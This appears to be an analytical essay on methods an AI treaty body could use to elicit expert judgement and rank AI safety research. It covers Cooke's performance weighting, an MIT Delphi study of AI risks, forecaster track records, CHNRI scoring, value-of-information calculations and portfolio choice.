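Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. The organisers mix the questions they care about with "seed" questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers would fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

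An expert's weight is

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

where C is the calibration score, I is the information score and α is a cut-off below which the expert's answers do not count. The organisers then divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

The calibration score compares the expected shares p with the shares s that the expert actually achieved on N seed questions:

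C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

The sum runs over the four bins and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. An empty bin adds nothing. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, whose distribution is a standard one for testing whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. C is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It ranges from near 0 for a terrible record to near 1 for an excellent one.

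Calibration alone would reward vagueness, since an expert can catch most true answers by giving enormous ranges. The information score counteracts this:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

Here r is the fraction of the plausible range of answers that the expert's bin covers. The score is higher when an expert puts most of the probability in a small part of that range.

For example, suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A is cautious, and the interval between her 5% and 95% values covers a quarter of the plausible range. Expert B's interval covers a tenth. Both intervals sit in the centre of the plausible range, with the 50% value in the middle. Nine of the ten true answers fall inside A's intervals and six fall inside B's.

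| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score C | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score I | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| C × I | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Performance weight | 79% | 21% |
| Chance that inspectors miss most hidden training runs | 10% | 40% |

The bottom row shows the combined chance, which is the result the treaty body wants. It is 25% with equal weights and about 16% with performance weights (0.79 × 10% + 0.21 × 40%). If the body had decided to fund better inspection methods whenever the chance exceeded 20%, the choice of weights would determine whether the project was funded.

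Expert B's greater precision only partly makes up for her poor calibration. This is typical of the method, because calibration scores differ between experts by much larger factors than information scores do. If just four true answers had fallen inside B's ranges, with three below and three above, her calibration score would have been about 0.002, and most cut-offs would have excluded her.

However, ten questions is a small sample, and B may have been unlucky. The formula gives a perfectly calibrated expert about a 10% chance of doing as badly as B, and an exact count gives about 6%. The organisers also need seed questions that resemble the real ones, because good answers about chip failure rates would be little evidence of how well someone judges the behaviour of states.

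### The MIT study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in 2025 by a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. It invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through targeted outreach or a public self-nomination form, which may have attracted people who were already worried about AI.

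The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of the comments. The survey form showed them their earlier answers, which they could change. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Losing a fifth of a panel matters if those who leave hold different views from those who stay, so a treaty body should compare the two groups' first-round answers.

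The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They rated each risk twice, once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

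The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
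| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The percentages also overlap. A treaty body that funded the first three risks and rejected the fourth would be basing that decision on a difference of 0.02 points.

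With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. AI misalignment dropped by eight percentage points to 9%, below environmental harm at 12%. But different people rated these two risks, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. If so, the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk.

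One question avoided this problem by asking the whole panel to pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The difference may mean that people outside a specialism notice different dangers, or that they were considering concerns that the severity scale left out.

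The comments reveal further ambiguities. One participant gave the example of a formula for kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. It was unclear whether experts should count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the most likely alternative would cause. An expert who counts all of them will give a much higher rating than one who counts only the additional deaths, even if both expect the same events. The term "pragmatic mitigations" was also open to interpretation. The organisers deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

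Public reporting of the results left out some of these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons skills or do enough harm to kill millions of people. But the study's scale also counts a large financial loss or a collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, so experts could have had those in mind too. The 21% figure is the panel's average belief, and Saeri and colleagues state that it is not a calibrated estimate of how often such events happen.

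Adding the risks up would also be a mistake. If 18 independent events each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. The risks in the study are not independent, because one disaster could count under several headings and a single cause could set off several disasters. The experts never estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

### Why a list of risks is not a research agenda

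A treaty body has to rank research projects, but Saeri and colleagues ranked dangers without asking how far anyone could reduce each one or which measures would work. They propose a separate Delphi study to answer those questions.

The drop in a risk between the two scenarios does not reliably show where research would help. Competitive dynamics fell by ten percentage points, among the largest drops for any risk. This may mean that efforts to reduce the risk pay off, but the experts may also have been thinking of measures already under way, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Even a real drop might have nothing to do with research. States could slow a race between AI companies by agreeing to common rules, and another study of the race might add little.

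A risk that barely falls is just as hard to interpret. Today's tools may be too weak and research could supply better ones, which would make the risk an excellent research topic. The obstacle may also be political. Several experts thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that build AI are also in the best position to profit from it. A better technical safeguard would not change that, though research on competition law might.

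Each risk also covers many possible research projects. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both military drones and lone criminals using a chatbot. A body that gave this risk top priority would still have to choose between measuring how much a chatbot helps an amateur biologist and developing software that repairs hospital computers faster. The panel's ratings can help the body judge how important a risk is, but to choose between projects it would need other judgements about what research can achieve.

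### How well AI experts have predicted progress

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because someone good at forecasting elections may not be able to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated. Nobody can fully check the catastrophe estimates until 2030, but researchers can already compare some predictions about AI from other panels with events.

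In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament with 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI progress, and the panel had thought the actual outcome unlikely in all four cases.

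| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster progress in language models probably caused all four surprises, which were in the same direction, so they count against the forecasts more like one large error than four separate ones. However, later surveys suggest that the error continued.

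The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader cautioned in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

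The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 also look too low. They were for the longest software task that an AI system could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system managed 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already most of the increase that the experts had expected by the end of the year.

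Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, made numerical predictions about 2025. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts drawn from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research at OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier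 than the benchmark tasks.

Accuracy depends on what people are predicting as well as on who they are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, with what happened. They did fairly well on most of the five benchmarks and less well on revenue, risk ratings and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

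A treaty body could not tell from this evidence whether the MIT panel's estimates are too low or too high. The panel's probabilities of catastrophe may be too low if the experts underestimated how fast AI will improve. But Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, so the estimates may be too high. In the 2022 tournament, participants' probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while the MIT panel defined it as one million. Because of this difference, comparing the two sets of estimates cannot show which panel was right.

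A treaty body could compare its experts' forecasts with a simple extension of the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the trend, and even the panel's median forecast did not clearly beat it. For quantities with a good historical record, such as the compute used in training, the body could extend the trend first and ask experts only why it might not continue.

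### Judgements that nobody can score

A judgement that one line of research is more promising than another usually has no definite answer to check it against and no date for checking it, unlike a forecast of a test score. Suppose a panel prefers interpretability to unlearning, and states fund interpretability as a result. If it succeeds, unlearning might also have succeeded with the same money, and if it fails, it may still have been the better choice. The panel's judgement also affects the outcome, because the direction the panel prefers receives the funds and attracts the best students.

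Performance weighting has a serious problem here because Cooke's model needs seed questions that have known answers and resemble the real ones, and there are hardly any research directions whose promise has a known numerical value. Organisers could test the experts on how well they predict benchmark scores instead, but someone who predicts scores well may have poor judgement about which ideas will matter in ten years. She might just be good at extending trends, which is little help in judging a method that nobody has tried.

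Some people are better forecasters than others, at least for events in the near future. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. It is much less clear whether this skill extends to long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks was close to zero. The most accurate people held much the same range of views as the least accurate, so their records were little help in deciding whom to believe, though this does not prove that accurate forecasters judge distant risks badly.

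AI forecasters have a similar limit. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the best systems roughly level with superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. These systems could answer a treaty body's ordinary forecasting questions quickly and cheaply. But a funder mainly needs to know how much the risk would fall if states paid for the research, which is a conditional question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but nobody has published a good measure of how much.

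Even a correct conditional forecast might not help the treaty body rank priorities. For example, states may double their spending on AI control after a frightening incident, when more incidents are likely. A forecaster could then correctly predict that higher spending will be accompanied by more incidents, even though the spending prevents some of them. The treaty body needs to know what effect the spending has, but it will not be able to observe what would have happened if states had spent a different amount.

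The treaty body could partly test its experts' judgement by asking smaller questions whose answers can be checked. A panel could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a funded unlearning method will withstand 5,000 steps of hostile retraining instead of today's few hundred, or that an independent laboratory will replicate a project's main result. IDEA groups have already had some success in predicting replication. Over several years the body would learn which experts give reliable answers about research. However, projects with a clear test and an early deadline could look better than slower work of greater value, so these forecasts should inform the panel's judgement and not replace it.

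Supporters of structured methods reasonably reply that a treaty body that gives up on elicitation still has to choose, and will then rely on whatever an official or a committee decides in a meeting. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, make this point about natural resource management, where expert judgement often comes from informal and largely untested procedures, although structured ones can improve it. They think managers have been slow to adopt structured procedures mainly because they have seen too few worked examples that fit their limits on time and money.

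Structured methods have some benefits even when nobody is scored. Collecting first answers privately preserves views that a meeting might suppress, and written reasons let outsiders find a mistake years later. Combining answers also helps when nobody knows who the best expert is. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. However, a median cancels only errors that point in different directions, so it did not correct the forecasts of AI progress, where most of the panel had made the same mistake.

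The evidence for structured methods comes from questions with known answers, so supporters have to assume that the benefits extend to judgements about which research is promising. That seems reasonable for clearing up misunderstandings and limiting the influence of rank, because misunderstandings and rank can distort judgements on any question. It is less reasonable for weighting experts by their performance. A structured result can also mislead, because a figure such as "21.5%" looks more like a measurement than an official's hunch does.

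A treaty body would do best to judge research directions using IDEA with equal weights, and to publish the full spread of answers beside the median. It could keep Cooke's weights for narrower questions. To estimate how long a chip meter would take to build, for example, it could test its experts on how long finished hardware projects took to develop.

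## How candidate topics are scored and ranked

IDEA can improve a panel's judgement about which research is promising, but the panel's members must first agree on what "promising" means. One expert may mean the size of the danger, and another the chance of a useful result within two years. Scoring methods divide the judgement into criteria that experts rate separately, then combine the ratings into one number per topic. The choice of criteria can move a topic dozens of places in the ranking, so a treaty body should choose them before anyone knows which topics would benefit.

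### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropic funders compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. With careful definitions, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first fraction is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the same sum increases a small field's funding by a larger percentage. Suppose funders spend $2 million a year on detecting hidden AI training and $50 million on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. An extra $1 million raises spending by 50% in the first field and by 2% in the second. If each 1% increase solves the same share of either problem, the extra million solves a share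 25 times as large in the first field. It therefore does five times as much good there, even if solving the whole second problem would do five times as much good as solving the whole first one.

This reasoning fails when a project needs a minimum sum to start. If a prototype chip meter costs $30 million, an extra $1 million achieves nothing, however neglected the field is. The result also depends on how broadly the funder defines each field, as it does when researchers count papers.

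### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues produced the most detailed ranking of AI safety research so far. They started from a 2024 review of open problems, revised the list with about 15 experts, and divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories. They then invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published on one of the areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

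In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area on two statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. The researchers multiplied the average importance rating by the average tractability rating to get a "promise" score out of 25.

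| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting how capabilities emerge with scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
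| Tests for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities. Theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom, and the lowest-ranked area, the mathematics of how training finds good parameters, scored 4.67. The survey did not cover neglectedness separately, but the tractability ratings partly reflect it because an extra $10 million usually achieves more where little money has been spent.

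All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area an average "agree" or better on both statements. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism. But most respondents were probably rating their own fields, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much they favoured their own work.

The published ranking covers only 76 areas, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either statement. The 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They also include methods for preventing AI from concentrating power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research, both of which matter for continuity. The MIT panel later chose power centralisation as its second-highest concern. A treaty body that funded only ranked areas would exclude research on power centralisation merely because too few respondents had rated it.

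### How easily the order changes

Capability forecasting ranks first because of three importance ratings, all 5. If a fourth expert had rated its importance 3, the average would have been 4.5 and the score 4.5 × 4.25 = 19.1. It would then have tied for fourth with tests for cyberattack skills.

A common remedy is to pull averages based on few ratings towards the average for the whole survey. Suppose the organisers add four imaginary ratings to each area on both criteria, at roughly the survey-wide averages of 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. These would affect an area with three real ratings much more than an area with 16. Agent oversight would move from fourth to first with a score of 17.6. Detecting hidden abilities, which has 16 ratings on each criterion, would move from sixth to second with 17.5. Capability forecasting would be third with 16.7, and tests for chemical, biological,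 radiological and nuclear dangers would fall from second to eighth. The choice of four is arbitrary, but adding these ratings is better than taking an average of three ratings at face value.

The budget in the tractability statement matters even more. "Access control and interface hardening" (restricting who can reach a model and how) scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and its combined score of 13.06 put it 44th. If a larger budget raised its tractability to 4.25, it would tie for third with 20.19. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such areas. A treaty body could ask about tractability at several budgets, such as $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and rank the areas separately for each.

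The wording of the importance statement also matters for a treaty. Seals that reveal tampering ranked 48th, and hardware that monitors and verifies how chips are used ranked 49th, although inspectors might rely on both. Respondents judged how far each area would reduce harm, without being asked to assume that states needed to enforce an agreement. They also disagreed more about these two areas than about most. The same people might give quite different ratings if a treaty body asked them, "Would this help states enforce the treaty?"

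Errors can enter a ranking after the experts have rated the topics. O'Brien and colleagues write that their published top 15 contains only areas with an average of at least 4 on both criteria. Two entries fall below 4 on tractability: safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50). Two areas that meet the cut-off on both criteria, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing from the list. Readers can find the error because the full table is public. A similar error by a treaty body could deprive a laboratory of a grant, so the body should publish its ratings too.

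A deeper problem is that agreement on a five-point scale does not measure how much good a project would do. An expert who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce risk gives both a 5, even if she thinks one would prevent a hundred times as much harm. Multiplying such ratings therefore does not estimate good per extra dollar, although the calculation looks similar, and an area that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as promising as one that scores 10.

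### The CHNRI method

Health researchers have much more experience with scoring research ideas. In 2005 the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) received World Bank funding to develop a method for setting research priorities. Rudan (2016), who led the method's development, describes it in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. *Ideometrics* counts more than 200 published exercises that used the method, a few of them outside health.

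The organisers begin by defining the context: whose health they want to improve, which diseases they are concerned with, where, how soon, and how much risk the funder will accept. Experts then propose research ideas, and the organisers merge similar ones, which often leaves between 100 and 200. To avoid overlooking a whole type of research, they look for ideas under four headings:

- **Description** measures a problem and its causes, such as how often AI agents evade monitoring.
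- **Delivery** looks for ways to make better use of existing tools, such as getting companies to install safeguards they already have.
- **Development** improves existing tools, for example by making unlearning withstand more hostile retraining.
- **Discovery** looks for entirely new tools.

The experts then score every idea on each criterion. They answer "yes" (1), "no" (0) or "undecided" (0.5), and leave the answer blank if they do not know enough. For example, in *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, the experts judged whether each research question was well framed, whether a study could answer it, and whether that study would get ethical approval without major concerns.

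The score for one criterion, S, is the average of the answers that are not blank. If six of ten experts answer "yes", two "no" and one "undecided", and one leaves a blank, the score is 6.5 / 9, or 72%. The overall research priority score is the weighted average across the criteria:

RPS = Σ (w × S) / Σ w

Here w is the weight of each criterion. All the weights are equal unless funders or other stakeholders decide otherwise.

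The table shows the five standard criteria, with the questions from an exercise on newborn health and a possible version for an AI treaty.

| Criterion | Newborn health | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Can researchers answer the question ethically? | Can researchers answer it safely, with the access they have? |
| Effectiveness | Could the knowledge lead to an intervention that works? | Could it lead to a working safeguard or a better treaty decision? |
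| Deliverability | Could health services deliver it, and would people accept it? | Could states and companies use it, and would they accept it? |
| Maximum impact | Could it improve newborn health substantially? | Could it substantially reduce a threat to continuity? |
| Equity | Could it reach the most vulnerable groups? | Would it protect countries without their own AI industry? |

Rudan encourages organisers to adapt the criteria to their purpose. For AI, they should add a criterion on dual use, such as whether the results would mainly help people reduce risk rather than build dangerous systems.

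### What averaging and crowds can do

When scores are averaged, high scores on some criteria can hide a very low score on another. Suppose an idea scores 20% for maximum impact and 90%, 80%, 85% and 75% on the other four criteria. Its overall score is 70%, the same as an idea that scores 70% on every criterion. But the first idea would do little to reduce the risk, even if the study succeeded and everyone adopted the result. Organisers can avoid this by setting a minimum for each criterion. A minimum of 50%, for example, would remove the first idea before anyone calculated an overall score.

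CHNRI experts do not discuss the ideas with each other, because Rudan thinks that even a Delphi exercise lets its managers or a few forceful participants sway the rest. A treaty body could still let experts discuss the wording of the questions, as IDEA does, and then collect their scores in private.

The number of scorers also affects the ranking. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a later paper in the same series, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) studied an exercise in which 91 experts had scored 205 ideas on newborn health. They repeatedly drew random samples of these experts and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full panel's. With 15 experts, a typical sample shared 12 of its top 20 ideas with the full panel, compared with about two if the scores had been random. With 55 experts it shared 15, and larger samples matched the panel only slightly better.

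By this standard, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had too few raters. Only three of its 76 ranked areas had at least 15 ratings on both criteria. The two exercises used different scales, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but a treaty body should try to recruit about 50 scorers who can each judge most of the list. This may be difficult in AI safety because few people know both hardware security and interpretability.

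A stable ranking can still be wrong if most of the panel shares the same errors. Yoshida and colleagues drew every sample from the same 91 people, so their test could not detect such errors. The results also depend on who is on the panel. The 61 researchers and 30 non-researchers agreed on only ten of their top 20 ideas, though part of that difference is due to chance because the groups were small. Experts in low- and middle-income countries gave a median overall score of 72%, compared with 57% from experts in rich countries.

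Some organisers now use AI as a second opinion. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* compares 42 experts' scores with ChatGPT's output and treats the agreement as support for the experts' priorities. This is weak support because a language model has learned from much of the same literature the experts have read.

The context set for a scoring exercise can determine which topics rank highest. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) ran five CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child deaths, to support a United Nations goal due in 2015. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, reports that all five largely favoured research on health policy and systems, because the experts thought better use of existing treatments would save the most lives. O'Brien and colleagues could not have obtained a similar result for AI, because they left out policy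 research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus judged that established methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, which suggests that research on how to put such methods into practice would score well if a treaty body included it.

To measure how strongly people prefer one topic to another, WHO also asked representatives of funding organisations to divide an imaginary $100 among the ten top priorities for each cause of death. The average amounts in the 16 completed sheets ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Experts could divide a fixed sum among AI research topics in the same way, which would force them to choose between topics they might otherwise all rate 5.

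### Value of information

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something first. Calculating it requires a specific decision, so it is harder to use than a rating scale, but research that is merely interesting is much less likely to score well.

Suppose states must decide whether to keep a restriction on AI training. Keeping it means a loss of 10, in whatever unit they use. Lifting it means no loss if the new systems are safe and a loss of 200 if they are unsafe. The states think there is a 0.1 probability that the systems are unsafe, so lifting the restriction has an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. They should keep it and accept the loss of 10.

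Suppose states could learn for certain from a study whether the systems are safe. They would then keep the restriction only if the systems were unsafe, which would lower their expected cost from 10 to 0.1 × 10 = 1. The study would be worth 9, so states should pay up to that amount for it.

No real study is perfect. The states are indifferent between keeping and lifting the restriction when the probability of danger is 10 / 200 = 0.05. A study can help them only if it might move the probability below this point. In general, its value is

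min(10, 200p) − E[min(10, 200q)]

where p is the probability before the study, q is the probability after it, and E is the average over the possible results.

| Study | What states do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth | Lift if safe, keep if unsafe | 9 |
| Moves the probability to 0.02 or 0.18, equally likely | Lift at 0.02, keep at 0.18 | 3 |
| Moves the probability to 0.06 or 0.14, equally likely | Keep either way | 0 |
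| Test that is right 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe systems alike | Lift if the systems pass | 6.2 |
| Test that passes 90% of safe systems and half of unsafe ones | Keep either way | 0 |

A pass on the last test lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.8%, which is still above 5%, so states would keep the restriction whatever the result. The test would have some value if it caught 60% of unsafe systems, and a value of 6.2 if it caught 90%. Researchers who propose a safety test should therefore state how accurate they expect it to be, and the treaty body should check whether that accuracy could change a decision.

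States that start with different beliefs will value the same study differently. A state that puts the probability at 0.04 already wants to lift the restriction, so a study is useful to it only if the result might push the probability above 0.05. A treaty body would have to repeat the calculation for a range of beliefs. It would also have to agree on the losses, including the figure of 200, which depends on a disputed judgment about how bad a catastrophe would be.

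The method measures only the value of information, so it leaves out the benefit of inventions. For example, a new way to control AI systems might cut the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.01. States could then lift the restriction at an expected cost of 2, which is 8 less than the cost of keeping it, without learning anything new about the old systems. A treaty body would need to estimate that benefit separately before comparing the invention with a study.

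### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find questions for value-of-information calculations. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

In a typical interview, the expert first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would greatly raise the expert's estimate. The expert gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had happened, then repeated the exercise for two later dates. These events and probabilities form a conditional tree.

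McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. If c is the event, U is extinction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the value of a question is

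P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

A question scores highly if both answers are reasonably likely and at least one would change the forecaster's mind a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues divided each score by the highest possible for that forecaster, which gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove.

They compared 13 of their questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths to which the authorities respond ineffectively, and on average its answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty. The most informative popular question, whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, would remove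 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates, the difference was not statistically significant.

These results come from only eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical about extinction from AI, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether researchers had aligned AI. In 2030, McCaslin and colleagues will be able to run a better test by checking whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

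The main weakness for a treaty body is that the scores measure how much a result changes beliefs, not how much it improves a decision. The study that moves the probability of danger from 0.1 to either 0.06 or 0.14 would not help states decide about the restriction, but by the institute's measure it would remove 2.8% of the uncertainty, more than all but two of the 23 questions compared. Many of the most informative events are also disasters, not research that a treaty body could commission.

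The interviews could still be very useful if the interviewer ended by asking each expert what finding by 2028 would persuade them to lift a restriction or tighten a threshold, instead of asking about extinction. The treaty body could then ask researchers which of those findings a study could deliver. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, because writing all 75 questions took a lot of work.

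### Why a portfolio can beat a ranked list

A funder who follows a ranked list pays for projects from the top down until the money runs out. This works less well when the value of each project depends on the others, as it often does in AI safety.

Several highly ranked projects may fail for the same reason. Suppose a treaty body can fund two projects. Two proposals for safety tests each have a 60% chance of success, but they succeed or fail together because both will fail if models learn to recognise tests. A third proposal, for limiting the damage a misbehaving system can do, has a 40% chance and does not depend on tests. If the body funds projects by rank, it will choose the two tests and have a 60% chance that at least one project succeeds. Funding one test and the third proposal would raise that chance to 76% (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). This matters for the list by O'Brien and colleagues because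 tests for dangerous capabilities fill many of its top places.

Other projects are worth much more together. A method for locating chips or a method for checking what they compute would, if used alone, leave a state some way to cheat. Experts who score the two projects separately may give each a modest rating, although the methods together could make a treaty enforceable.

A body with $100 million could fund ten projects of $10 million each or one large programme on access control. In CHNRI exercises, the organisers define a "preferred style of investing" before scoring begins. A funder may put most of its money into one or a few expensive, high-risk ideas, such as a new vaccine, or spread it over many ideas with different levels of risk. Rudan stresses that the scores are not instructions on where to invest. He compares them to information about companies on the stock market, which investors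 use to build their own portfolios.

A treaty body could divide its budget between verification, evidence for relaxing restrictions, and resilience, and use scores only to choose projects within each part. The experts would then not have to compare a chip meter with a plan for restarting food production. Fixed shares could protect weak projects, because each part of the budget would gain defenders. The body could limit this by requiring a minimum score for every project and moving any unspent money to the other parts.

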